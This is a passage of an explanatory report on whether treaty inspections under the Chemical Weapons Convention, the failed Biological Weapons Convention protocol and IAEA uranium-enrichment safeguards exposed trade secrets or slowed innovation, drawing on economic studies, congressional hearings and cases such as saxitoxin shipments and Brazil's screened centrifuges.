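Former inspectors could fairly often take what they learned to another company. The OPCW lets most of its professional staff stay for no more than seven years, and 199 of the staff covered by this rule left between 2009 and 2012. Inspectors need industry experience to get the job, so some probably return to industry afterwards. A former inspector who remembers how one company arranged its equipment could pass that on to another without stealing a document or even knowingly breaking the secrecy agreement. If Brock's description of that agreement still holds, it also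 expires after five years.

But chemical engineers often move between rival companies, and they take with them what they learned over years in a plant. An inspector gets about a day at a discrete organic chemical plant, less than half the time the Monsanto engineer had for spying. Inspections therefore probably add little to what companies already lose when their staff change jobs.

### Whether secrets stayed safe because inspectors saw little

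Commerce Department staff and the OPCW's inspectors settled their early disputes over access, but the boundary of a plant site can still be at issue during an inspection. A large chemical complex can contain several businesses inside one fence. Under the American rules, a plant site is the area under one operator's control, so a company with separate businesses can declare a smaller area than the whole complex. Inspectors then have no automatic right to inspect the other businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises such companies to give the declared area its own name, so that inspectors know before they arrive that it doesn't cover the whole complex. The company must justify the boundary with official documents.

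Companies can keep inspectors away from sensitive areas of a site. At Schedule 3 and discrete organic chemical plants, inspectors do not need a full mass balance and only spot-check documents such as production logs to confirm that output falls within the declared range. Those plants accounted for nearly three-quarters of inspections in 2024, so most of the OPCW's clean record comes from visits in which inspectors had little need to see anything valuable.

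Some supporters of the treaty thought this caution had gone too far. *The CWC and the BWC* criticised "unnecessary limitations" on inspectors in 2000 and blamed several member states rather than the chemical industry, which it described as happy with the procedures. In the same issue Tom Inch, who chaired the committee advising Britain's treaty officials, complained that the OPCW was so secretive that his committee could not judge how well inspections worked in other countries. Pugwash's *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (1998) reports that participants had already pointed out that the OPCW could readjust the balance between confidentiality and openness as it gained experience.

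Inspectors can do their job without seeing much that a competitor would want. Their main aim at most plants is to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, and many signs of nerve-agent production are unrelated to a company's own process. The bureau's list includes armed guards, guard dogs, blast protection, decontamination equipment, gas monitors and medical staff ready to treat poisoning. A company can show inspectors that it has none of these, or explain why it does, and keep its catalyst secret. The list also includes the metal a reactor is made of, which is more sensitive because it may give clues to how hot or corrosive the reaction is.

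Inspectors' limited access probably explains much of the good record, but the inspections may still have been strong enough to catch a violation. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the reports showing what inspectors checked are confidential. To test whether inspections can catch violations without exposing trade secrets, a government could hide a harmless imitation of a weapons line in a working plant and let the company limit access as companies do now. It could then ask the inspectors whether they had found the line and what else they had learned about the plant.

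## Whether inspected industries became less competitive or inventive

If inspections leaked secrets or distracted chemists, the harm should eventually appear in a company's sales, patents or research spending, even if the company never noticed it, reported it or connected it to the inspections. But no published study isolates the effect of CWC inspections on research, patents, trade or where companies build their plants, so the available evidence is indirect.

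### Why nobody has measured the effect of inspections

Economists often measure a rule's effect by comparing companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. If patents fall by 8% among the covered companies and 3% among the others, the rule probably caused the difference of five percentage points. Biggi (2024), in *Assessing Policy Impact on Chemical Inventions*, used this method to study the Stockholm Convention, a treaty that restricts long-lasting pollutants, by comparing patents related to those pollutants with patents on other pesticides. Doria (2010) looked for effects of European chemical restrictions by linking 986 of them to 17 fields of technology in patent records.

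Those rules limit what companies may sell, so they can affect a whole line of products for years. A CWC inspection lasts a few days, and most plants rarely have one. The United States hosts about 20 a year and had just over 640 declared plant sites in 2006. If each inspected plant produced 10% fewer inventions that year, which would be a serious loss, the average across all declared sites would fall by only 0.3%, less than the normal yearly variation in patent counts.

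Companies for comparison are also hard to find. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty, and none of them is a useful stand-in for Germany or Japan. Comparing member countries is risky because companies can influence how strictly their governments apply the treaty. Liu (2017) studied this influence in *The Role of Multinational Corporations in Chemical Nonproliferation*. If countries with powerful chemical companies obtain lighter inspections, those companies may do well for reasons unrelated to inspection.

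Comparing companies within one country would not isolate the effect of inspections, because the inspected companies also face the treaty's paperwork and trade limits.

Larger forces were also changing the industry. In *Meeting the Challenge*, published a year before the treaty took effect, Lenz and Lafrance (1996) expected most growth to come from developing countries and American chemical companies to put a rising share of their investment in plants and equipment abroad. Lenz was the economics director of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, and Lafrance worked at the Commerce Department. A company that built its next plant in Asia after 1997 was therefore following a trend that the industry had predicted before inspections began.

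National statistics are too broad to show much about the effects of inspection. According to Lenz and Lafrance, the industry received about one in eight American patents, but it included some 9,125 corporations making more than 70,000 products, among them medicines, soap and paint. Inspectors have never visited most of these companies.

Trade figures for the listed chemicals would be a more precise measure, but they are unreliable. Governments report their imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to the OPCW every year, but discrepancies between the reports make the trade hard to track, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). Economists have still detected falls in trade after other treaties restricted hazardous chemicals, so the figures might show a large effect from the CWC's trade rules, but they would not show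 a small effect from its inspections.

### What the US government certifies each year

The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the treaty. Condition 9 requires the president to certify every year that the treaty is not significantly harming the legitimate business of American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. In 2004 President George W. Bush passed this duty to the Secretary of Commerce. This certification is the closest thing to a regular official test of whether the treaty harms innovation.

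But Condition 9 covers only the treaty's limits on access to, and production of, Schedule 1 chemicals, and most companies that host inspectors have none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), a notice inviting companies to comment, mentions inspection among the rules for declared Schedule 1 facilities, but the United States has no declared industrial Schedule 1 plants, so no company currently has such an inspection to comment on. The government could truthfully certify that the Schedule 1 limits were harmless even if inspections were harming makers of other chemicals.

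The Schedule 1 limits could affect drug development. A company must notify the government 200 days before it sets up a facility to make more than 100 grams of these chemicals a year, and the government must approve the facility. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) reminded companies that the rule can apply even when a chemical such as a nitrogen mustard is only an intermediate in making another product. A drug maker that found a better process using such an intermediate might have to wait more than six months to start production.

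The bureau invites comments on these effects each year and asks for figures as well as descriptions. In its notices for 2017 and 2024, it did not report how many comments companies had sent in earlier years or what they said. Without that information, the certification is weak evidence even about Schedule 1 chemicals, because companies might have been content or might not have known about the request for comments.

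When the Bureau of Industry and Security requested comments in *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017), it refused to consider confidential ones. A company whose secret drug project had suffered would have had to describe the damage publicly. By 2024 the bureau accepted confidential comments if the company also supplied a public version, so any lack of complaints since then is stronger evidence that inspections did little harm. In both years, companies had only 30 days to respond, over the Christmas holidays.

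The Bureau of Industry and Security also runs the regulations whose effects it assesses. Its *About the CWC* lists the bureau's aims as showing that the United States complies while protecting business information and keeping companies' costs low. Those aims give officials a reason to listen to complaints, but also a reason to conclude that they have succeeded.

In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies what would happen if governments added five families of chemicals to Schedule 1. This question was more useful because companies could answer it before the rule took effect, while governments could still change it. The saxitoxin case shows what can happen when a chemical's peaceful users do not get the exemption they need in time.

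### How a notice rule delayed shellfish tests

Saxitoxin is a nerve poison that certain algae produce. Shellfish absorb it, and people who eat them can become paralysed and die. The US Army isolated the toxin in the 1950s and investigated it as a weapon, and negotiators later put it in Schedule 1. According to the OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014), some negotiators thought Schedule 2 would have been more appropriate.

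Food safety laboratories need tiny amounts of saxitoxin to test whether shellfish are safe. In the 1990s the only internationally accepted test used mice, and laboratories calibrated it with a saxitoxin sample of known strength. More than 30 countries had monitoring programmes. They could not order a year's supply at a convenient time, because nobody could predict when or where toxic algae would bloom.

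The treaty required governments to notify the OPCW 30 days before sending any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical to another country. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that laboratories that had previously received new supplies within days could now wait six or eight weeks. Scientists from several countries signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk. The seminar's report identifies no deaths caused by late shipments, but it concludes that the delays were hampering legitimate research and would severely hamper quality control in fisheries.

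The damage to research was worse for a radioactive form of saxitoxin, which scientists used to study nerves, develop faster shellfish tests and look for an antidote. Supplies stopped except in countries that could purify saxitoxin themselves, and some antidote research halted. The notice period alone would not explain this, but the treaty also bans countries from re-exporting imported Schedule 1 chemicals to a third country, so a laboratory could not import saxitoxin, make it radioactive and export the result.

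These restrictions did little for security. One supplier shipped the toxin in units of 360 micrograms, less than the smallest dose known to have killed an adult. In one experiment, producing one gram took about eight tonnes of clams. Getting enough for a weapon from test kits would have taken an enormous number of them.

The scientists proposed an exception for shipments under 5 milligrams, about 14 of those units. Governments changed the treaty's rules on saxitoxin shipments, effective 31 October 1999, and Finland was the first to report that it had amended its law, according to OPCW (2000). The exception covers medical and diagnostic uses. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals*, an American laboratory now gives three days' notice to import up to 5 milligrams for those purposes. Other Schedule 1 imports, including saxitoxin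 for basic research, still require 45 days' notice.

This is a well-documented case of the treaty harming research, and no inspector was involved. The problem lasted two and a half years, even though the users were public health scientists whom nobody suspected of making weapons. They could easily prove the harm by comparing delivery times before and after the rule. A company that abandoned a product because of the treaty would find it much harder to prove its loss.

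### Whether American plants gained from avoiding inspections

OPCW inspectors first visited an American industrial plant in May 2000, well after they had started inspecting plants in other countries. Congress did not pass the law needed to carry out the treaty until October 1998, and government agencies then argued about their responsibilities. By mid-June 1999, when American companies had not yet filed declarations, the OPCW had inspected commercial plants 120 times, according to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a critical assessment of the treaty's first two years.

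This delay should have helped American companies if inspections seriously weakened their foreign rivals. Nobody appears to have tested whether they gained any business, and the effect would have been very hard to detect. Even if each of the 120 inspections had cost $107,000, the highest figure any of the first seven American companies reported, the total would have been under $13 million over two years, while American chemical exports were worth about $61 billion a year. Ordinary movements in exchange rates or oil prices would have hidden a difference of that size.

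Foreign governments still objected to the unequal treatment. Smithson reported that Italy, China, France and Germany had threatened to stop inspections in their countries until the United States declared its industry. Their companies carried a burden, however small, that American competitors avoided, and their governments could reasonably ask why the treaty's main sponsor was breaking it.

American law also reduced the number of plants that would have to declare. Governments and industry representatives had informally agreed that mixtures containing more than 30% of a Schedule 3 chemical should count, but Congress set the limit at 80%. An American factory could therefore leave a 50% mixture undeclared, while a foreign factory would declare it. Smithson wrote that the chemical industry had not asked for the higher limit, which fits the main trade association's support for the treaty.

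She was more worried that other countries would copy the United States. Two governments had already told the head of the OPCW that they would adopt another American exemption, which barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Many of her sources were anonymous, and she was trying to persuade Washington to change course. But the incentive she described is real, because a government that sees rivals getting lighter inspections can ask for the same treatment. Unequal inspection may therefore weaken a treaty long before it visibly affects trade.

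Some countries also reduced the burden on their companies by declaring too little. By March 1999 more than 90 of about 125 members had filed initial declarations, but several countries' declarations were apparently incomplete, inaccurate or missing. At American costs, a plant that makes discrete organic chemicals would save about $700 a year by staying undeclared, counting its paperwork and its share of an inspection every thirty years. That is too little to affect where a company builds a plant, and fear of losing a valuable process would be a stronger motive.

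### What surprise safety visits did to Californian companies

Better evidence on the effect of an inspector's visit comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Random selection matters because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, and a troubled company might have lost business anyway.

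Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or the companies' chances of survival. The inspections clearly changed how the companies operated, so the companies did not avoid business harm simply by ignoring them. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later studied a national American programme that also assigned some inspections at random, and found that inspections prevented about 9% of serious injuries over five years.

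This is encouraging for treaty inspections, which usually demand less of a company. A safety inspector can impose fines and order changes to machinery, while an OPCW inspection most often ends with a request to correct some paperwork. But the Californian study did not measure patents or research spending, and it might have missed a small loss of jobs or sales because companies differ so much. Fewer injuries also save an employer money, which could offset the cost of the inspection, whereas a chemical company gets no similar saving from proving that it does not make nerve agent.

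The study also cannot measure the effect of fearing an inspection. Every workplace in it, inspected or not, had to obey the same safety law, and the companies knew that an inspector might come. If that prospect discouraged companies from expanding, it would have affected both groups equally, and the comparison would not have detected it.

### Why some French companies innovate less as they approach 50 employees

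*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines this second kind of harm under French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees takes on many new duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. The paper uses records of French companies and their patents to test whether these duties discouraged invention.

They found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Companies of that size also increase their patenting less than others do when demand for their products rises. This is probably because a successful invention would make the company grow, and growing from 49 employees to 50 is expensive. They estimated with an economic model that the rules work like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce total French innovation by 5% to 6%. The drop near the threshold appears directly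 in the data, but the national estimate also depends on the model's assumptions.

The loss was concentrated in minor improvements. A company that expects a small improvement to add two employees may decide it is not worth the new duties, but one that expects a breakthrough to add two hundred will accept them.

The French and Californian results are compatible because they measure different things. The Californian study compared inspected and uninspected companies under the same rules. The French study examined permanent duties that begin when a company reaches a certain size, whether or not an inspector comes. A treaty could therefore have harmless inspections and still discourage growth, if crossing its thresholds were expensive enough.

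The CWC has thresholds too, measured in tonnes instead of employees. The table compares the treaty's cost with the profit on one chemical at four hypothetical American plants. It assumes a 10% profit margin and a price of $5 a kilogram for the discrete organic chemical and $20 for the Schedule 2 chemical. The treaty's cost is the cost of the annual declaration plus the average yearly cost of inspections. For Schedule 2 plants, the low end of the range uses the recent average cost of an inspection, and the high end uses the early average.

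| Hypothetical plant | Yearly output | Yearly profit | Treaty cost per year | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small discrete organic chemical plant | 200 tonnes | $100,000 | $700 | 0.7% |
| Larger discrete organic chemical plant | 2,000 tonnes | $1 million | $700 | 0.07% |
| Small Schedule 2 plant | 10 tonnes | $20,000 | $2,900 to $7,700 | About 15% to 40% |
| Larger Schedule 2 plant | 1,000 tonnes | $2 million | $2,900 to $7,700 | About 0.15% to 0.4% |

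For most plants the burden is well below the French 2.5%, so a similar effect on innovation is unlikely. Small Schedule 2 plants are the exception. Their owners might sensibly keep output just under 10 tonnes, the inspection threshold for many of these chemicals, or use a different chemical. Few companies are likely to be in this position, but some of them could be developing new products, which usually start with small volumes and low profits.

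The table may overstate the burden on a small Schedule 2 plant. The OPCW considers risk when it chooses sites, so it may visit small producers less often than the average used in the table, and a small plant may be cheaper to inspect. A government could also remove most of the burden by paying small companies for the staff time that inspections take.

### How governments could test for harm

The OPCW already chooses Schedule 3 and discrete organic chemical plants partly at random, so researchers could repeat the Californian study with them. They could compare inspected plants with plants that were equally likely to be selected but were not inspected, then follow their owners' patents, research spending and sales for five years. The OPCW inspected 140 plants in these two classes in 2025, so three years of inspections at that rate would provide about as many visits as the Californian study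 used.

Researchers would need government help, because the OPCW keeps much of the necessary information confidential. They would do best to start with companies that own a single plant, because a company such as Dow has so many laboratories and factories that the effect of one inspection would be undetectable in its company-wide figures.

That study would measure the effect of a visit but would miss companies that changed their plans to avoid one. To find those companies, governments could check the declarations they already hold to see whether Schedule 2 plants cluster just below the inspection threshold. Such a cluster would be the first direct evidence that inspections discourage companies from growing.

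## What happened in the drug and nuclear industries

Most of the chemical plants that host OPCW inspectors have few secrets worth stealing, so their good record may be a poor guide to industries with more to lose, such as drugs and uranium enrichment. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a microbe strain that fits in a test tube, and an enrichment company's may be a machine design that could help a government build nuclear weapons. Governments spent six years negotiating inspections that would have covered drug companies, but the talks collapsed in 2001. International inspectors have been entering the machine halls of enrichment plants since the 1980s.

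### What visits to drug companies would have involved

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union and Iraq signed it and hid weapons programmes behind apparently legitimate commercial work. In 1995 member governments began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would let international staff visit relevant sites. The negotiators' mandate, which Dando quotes, already reflected companies' worries. It told them to protect "sensitive commercial proprietary information" and avoid any negative impact on research and industrial development.

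At the end of March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text. Governments would declare the sites that would be most useful to a weapons maker. Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, a defence of the protocol, describes three kinds of on-site activity:

- transparency visits to declared sites chosen at random, which would imply no suspicion;
- clarification visits to settle questions about a declaration, including whether a government had left a site out;
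- challenge investigations of suspected violations, at declared or undeclared sites.

Most drug plants would not have had to declare anything, and the visits would have been milder than the CWC's routine inspections. The table compares the two. It draws on Brock's description of the CWC, Rosenberg's account of the 2001 text, and a February 2000 draft whose secrecy rules Pearson and Sims (2000) examined in *Article IV*.

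| | CWC routine inspection | Visit under the draft protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Inspectors may ask for them | Forbidden |
| Limits on access | Host and inspectors negotiate them | Host government decides |
| Confidential information in declarations | Companies must supply some | None |
| How long staff must keep secrets | Employment plus five years | No time limit |

The draft of February 2000 also gave a government 30 days to object before any employee gained access to confidential information about its territory. The new organisation would have recorded every use of confidential files and kept the records for ten years. The unlimited duty of secrecy would have closed a gap in the CWC's rules.

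According to Rosenberg, the United States had insisted on banning sampling and letting the host control access. It also weakened the stated purpose of the random visits, from confirming that a declaration was accurate to only making other governments more confident that it was consistent.

Such limited visits could still be useful. Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, argued that the best place to hide an illegal weapons programme is inside a legal one. If outsiders might visit a declared plant, a cheating government would have to worry that employees might give an odd answer or say too much. It would probably move the work to a secret site, which would be harder to supply and more suspicious if discovered. MacEachin made this case at a November 2001 briefing for members of Congress, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons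 Convention* (2001).

### Why drug companies objected

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main association of American drug companies, had backed the CWC but supported only parts of the biological protocol. Members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists described where they agreed and disagreed in a joint article, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues' *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (2000). Both groups accepted annual declarations and challenge investigations. The federation thought the milder visits were essential too, but PhRMA thought their value did not justify the risk to secrets and reputations.

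An innocent company had reason to accept challenge investigations, the harshest kind of inspection, and reject random visits, the mildest. A challenge investigation would require evidence of a violation and a vote by a council of member governments, so an innocent company could expect never to face one, but a random visit could come to any declared plant. Clarification visits worried companies because they fell in between. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, a set of Commerce Department slides by Brown, quotes a letter in which the heads of PhRMA and two other associations called these visits "low-threshold challenge inspections."

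Roger Majak, a Commerce Department official, explained the fear about trade secrets at a September 2000 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). He said that the secret in a chemical plant is often one catalyst or technique, which the company can easily withhold, and that much of the rest is public knowledge. In a biological plant, the secret can be in the genes of a living organism. A thief who obtains a few cells can grow more and may have the most important part of the production process, whereas someone who steals a chemical sample still has to work out how to make the product. According to an American law of 1999, the loss of a strain could cost a company billions of dollars.

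Majak concluded that sampling was "out of the question", and the 2001 text excluded it from visits. That removed much of the danger, though an inspector might still have smuggled out cells. Companies also worried about what visitors would see. Brown counts the layout of a production line, which is hard to cover up, as confidential business information.

Bad publicity was the other main worry. Dangerous microbes such as anthrax occur in nature, and the equipment that grows them is common in breweries and bakeries. Majak therefore thought false alarms were much more likely in biological inspections than in chemical ones. None of the first seven American chemical companies to host inspectors reported bad publicity, and Brock expected drug companies to face a similar risk. But a rumour about germ weapons could do more damage to a vaccine maker, which depends on the public's trust, than to a maker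 of industrial solvents.

In a July 1998 position paper, quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, PhRMA also warned that declarations and inspections would add regulatory expenses that ultimately affect the price of medicines. This was the weakest of its objections, because drug companies already host far more demanding inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and by countries that import their products.

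Companies also objected on security grounds. Seachrist reported in the trade press that they argued visits arranged well in advance would not catch anyone, because a violator could flush the equipment with bleach. Majak agreed that a modern plant could sterilise itself within hours. MacEachin replied that the visits did not have to find a weapon, as long as they made commercial plants an unattractive place to make one.

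In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement in which Russia, Britain and the United States checked one another's biological sites. The State Department handled the visit poorly, and drug companies became warier of international inspectors. Chemical companies had been able to rehearse inspections at their own plants while they helped write the CWC's rules, but many drug executives knew of biological inspections mainly through this episode.

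### What trial visits and expert studies found

Other governments, most of them American allies, reported 12 trial visits during the negotiations. According to Rosenberg, the governments concluded from all 12 that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that sites could protect confidential information. Half the visits involved more than one country or included foreign observers, which made them more realistic than most of the chemical trials. But Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol, and governments that volunteer for trials tend to be those that want inspections to work. Their agreement is good evidence that visits can take place without leaks, but weaker evidence about what would happen at a reluctant company with a valuable strain.

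The American government's own trials were less encouraging. In October 1995 the Defense Department held a trial visit at a vaccine plant. Susan Koch, a senior official there, told the House Committee on Government Reform that it had underscored the unique challenges of dealing with dual-use biological technology. Brown reports three findings from another American trial, at a site the government owned:

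- it was "almost impossible" to show that the site was not making biological weapons;
- the visitors learned a limited amount of proprietary information;
- they became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter, even though the hosts offered other ways to answer their questions.

The last finding is the most troubling for companies because it removes an alternative they have in chemical plants, where they can hide a recipe and let inspectors check quantities instead. Brown's slides explain why this does not work in biology. A single *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 15 minutes. With enough nutrients, one cell could grow to about a gram in 40 doublings, or ten hours. An inspector who compared what entered the plant with what left it would therefore learn almost nothing about whether someone had made a weapon. This leaves a company that hides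 something from inspectors with fewer other ways to prove its innocence.

The trial did not show how much a drug company would lose, because the site belonged to the government. The "limited" information the visitors obtained could have been trivial or valuable. Brown also used the results to argue that the industry's concerns were still valid, so he had no reason to play them down.

Independent experts were more optimistic about inspections but did not think the protocol was ready. For *House of Cards* (2001), the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, consulted 35 people from universities, drug and biotechnology companies, research institutes and defence firms, along with former inspectors. The report urged the government and the industry to test inspection methods thoroughly before anyone concluded a protocol, and warned that a premature agreement with unreliable methods could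 weaken the ban on biological weapons.

Some of the industry experts continued this work at another institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (CSIS, 2004) contains their plan for trial inspections at American drug plants. Over about five days, inspectors would tour the plant, examine its collection of microbes, read documents, interview staff and check the answers against one another. The company could black out secrets irrelevant to the treaty. At a manufacturing plant, the only sample inspectors would take automatically would be one from the final product.

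That last choice is a sensible compromise. A sample of the finished product would reveal little that rivals could not learn by buying it, unless the company had not yet launched it, whereas the strain that produces it may never leave the company. Other samples would have to wait until trials had shown that both companies and inspectors could accept the method.

The experts found 16 similarities between their plan and an FDA inspection. Where the two differed, the plan was usually less of a burden. They found it more demanding in only two ways, the number of visitors and possibly the length of the stay. They concluded that a trial would be a burden but not "an intolerable beast". However, FDA inspectors have better reasons than foreign visitors to keep what they see confidential, so the comparison is less reassuring about secrecy than about the burden on companies.

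The group included Will Carpenter, the former Monsanto executive who had helped lead the chemical industry's work on the CWC. He suggested that a chemical treaty would be 10 to 100 times as hard to monitor as a nuclear one, and a biological treaty 100 to 1,000 times as hard. The other experts had worked for companies such as Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, which gives weight to their view that inspectors could protect secrets. But CSIS had recruited people willing to design inspections, and they spoke for themselves rather than for their companies. Their plan also relied on a "dream team" of inspectors, which an international organisation might struggle to hire.

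The 1999 American law required the government to run trial inspections at companies, universities and government sites, but according to CSIS, both the Clinton and Bush administrations ignored it. The fear that visits would expose drug companies' secrets therefore shaped years of negotiation without being properly tested at the American companies that expressed it. The claim that the protocol's safeguards would have protected those companies was not properly tested there either.

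### Whether companies or officials brought the protocol down

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He argued that it would not improve verification and would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). He also cited the risk to confidential business information. The protocol needed general agreement, so the American decision ended the talks.

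James Leonard, who had helped negotiate the original convention, mostly blamed the drug industry. At the congressional briefing in November 2001, he said it had fought "every step of the way" against reasonable measures and had probably influenced the decision more than the military. Rosenberg thought officials had encouraged companies to complain and then used their objections to hide other concerns. She pointed out that European drug companies, often parts of the same multinationals, had worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. Leonard and Rosenberg both wanted the protocol to succeed and had no inside knowledge of how the final decision was made.

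Government officials also had strong doubts about the protocol. Mahley told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected it to make the BWC effectively verifiable. Edward Lacey, a State Department official, explained why at a July 2001 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002). The BWC bans work done for hostile purposes but allows the same work for peaceful ones, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. A government could also make a serious biological arsenal in a small room, because it would need only pounds of agent, compared with many tons for a similar chemical arsenal.

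The Defense Department wanted to protect its research on defences against germ weapons, and several agencies feared that the protocol would undermine export controls. Outside the government, the Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* argued that a cheating state would declare its weapons laboratories confidential and keep inspectors out.

The timing also suggests that the government's views mattered more than lobbying. PhRMA had published its objections by 1998, yet the Clinton administration kept negotiating. In September 2000 Mahley wrote that experience under the CWC had shown that inspections could protect confidential information, and that the effect on American sites should be manageable. Koch told the same hearing that about 270 on-site activities at American military sites under the CWC had, as far as her department knew, disclosed nothing sensitive. Ten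 months later Mahley warned about the risk to business secrets. No company had reported a new leak in between, but a new administration had taken office and reviewed the policy.

Companies were fairly quiet at the end. PhRMA declined to testify in September 2000, and Rosenberg wrote in mid-2001 that the industry's associations were avoiding a public position on the final text. The joint article had proposed an American law that would let site managers decide what visitors could see and let companies help prepare their own declarations. PhRMA's representatives wrote that such a law would ease their concerns and encourage support for the protocol.

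Lobbying still had an indirect effect. The United States had used the industry's concerns to argue for weaker visits, with no sampling and little access. Officials could then reject the protocol because its visits were too weak to catch anyone. If companies had asked for less protection, the draft would have been stronger, though an administration worried about export controls and secret defence research might have rejected it anyway. The government's doubts therefore seem to have been the main cause of the rejection, and the industry's objections made it easier to act on them.

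Governments have still not agreed on inspections. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), compliance and verification were on the agenda again in August 2025, twenty-four years after the talks collapsed.

### Why a uranium centrifuge is both a trade secret and a weapons risk

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, while weapons designers prefer about 90%. A centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas very fast, so that the slightly heavier atoms collect near the wall and the lighter ones near the centre. One centrifuge raises it very little, so a plant pipes thousands together in groups called cascades.

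Small improvements in centrifuges are worth a lot of money. A centrifuge that spins faster or lasts longer produces more enriched uranium for the same investment, so companies keep the materials, bearings and dimensions of their centrifuges secret. The same information would help a government that wanted a bomb, because centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons if the operator connects them differently or passes the uranium through them again.

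An OPCW inspector who leaks a process for making paint loses a company money, but if a nuclear inspector leaks a centrifuge design, the inspection itself may help another country build a bomb. Governments that want strict inspections therefore also have a strong reason to limit what inspectors see.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Brown summarises its basic method as detailed accounting for nuclear material, supported by visual checks, independent measurements, surveillance and unattended monitors. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can weigh the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave, measure the enrichment and compare the totals with the operator's records.

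Inspectors can do much of this work outside the centrifuge halls. But an operator could secretly bring in extra uranium, enrich it to weapons grade and remove it without changing the declared totals. To rule that out, inspectors need some way to check what happens inside the halls.

### How inspectors gained access to the machine halls

Companies and governments with centrifuges were reluctant to let international inspectors see them. Between 1980 and 1983, Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany worked on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Their discussions were called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project.

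They agreed on a system called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may enter the machine halls only a limited number of times a year, but the operator does not know when they will ask and must let them in within about two hours of the request. That is enough time to put away sensitive documents or cover a dismantled machine, but not to rebuild the pipework of a cascade and remove weapons-grade uranium.

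Inside an enrichment plant, inspectors follow an agreed route with escorts. They look for changes to the pipes and unexpected equipment for feeding in or removing uranium, and they can measure radiation. They see the outer casings of the centrifuges but do not open them, so they can check for the clearest signs of misuse, which are outside the casings, without seeing the most valuable parts.

In the 1990s the IAEA began having inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth so that laboratories could measure the enrichment of individual uranium particles on it. If they found a particle of weapons-grade uranium in a plant that is supposed to make only reactor fuel, the company would have to explain it, but the particle would not reveal how the company built its centrifuge rotors. Negotiators working on biological weapons inspections never found a comparable test, because the microbe that might prove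 a violation could also be the company's most valuable secret.

Treaty inspection places much greater demands on enrichment plants than on most chemical companies. Inspectors visit an enrichment plant many times a year, compared with once in several decades for most chemical companies. If frequent visits alone ruined commercial secrecy, the damage should be visible in the enrichment industry.

### Brazil's dispute over screened centrifuges

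Brazil tested the limits of this approach in 2004. A state company was installing centrifuges developed by the navy in a commercial plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Brazil put panels around the machines and refused to let IAEA inspectors see behind them. It argued that its design was unusually advanced and that visitors might copy it. The inspectors wanted a better view to make sure nobody could divert uranium behind the panels.

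Some outside experts suspected that Brazil might be hiding foreign technology it had obtained improperly, rather than its own invention. The panels made this impossible to check. The American biological trial had encountered the same problem. A company may cover something for an innocent reason, but outsiders can't confirm that reason while it is covered.

After months of argument, the two sides reached a compromise late in 2004. The centrifuges stayed hidden, but Brazil gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves connected to them. The plant opened in 2006.

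The compromise was reasonable because the IAEA's main job was to follow the uranium, and the uranium had to pass through those pipes. But inspectors who cannot see a centrifuge have a harder time judging how much it could produce if a government decided to make a bomb. Other countries could also ask for the same panels, and some might have worse reasons.

The dispute did not obviously delay Brazil's technology. The Resende plant opened about two years after the argument became public, but Brazil's enrichment programme had already been moving slowly for years because money was short, so we cannot tell from the opening date how much the inspectors delayed it, if at all.

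### Whether inspections slowed enrichment or leaked designs

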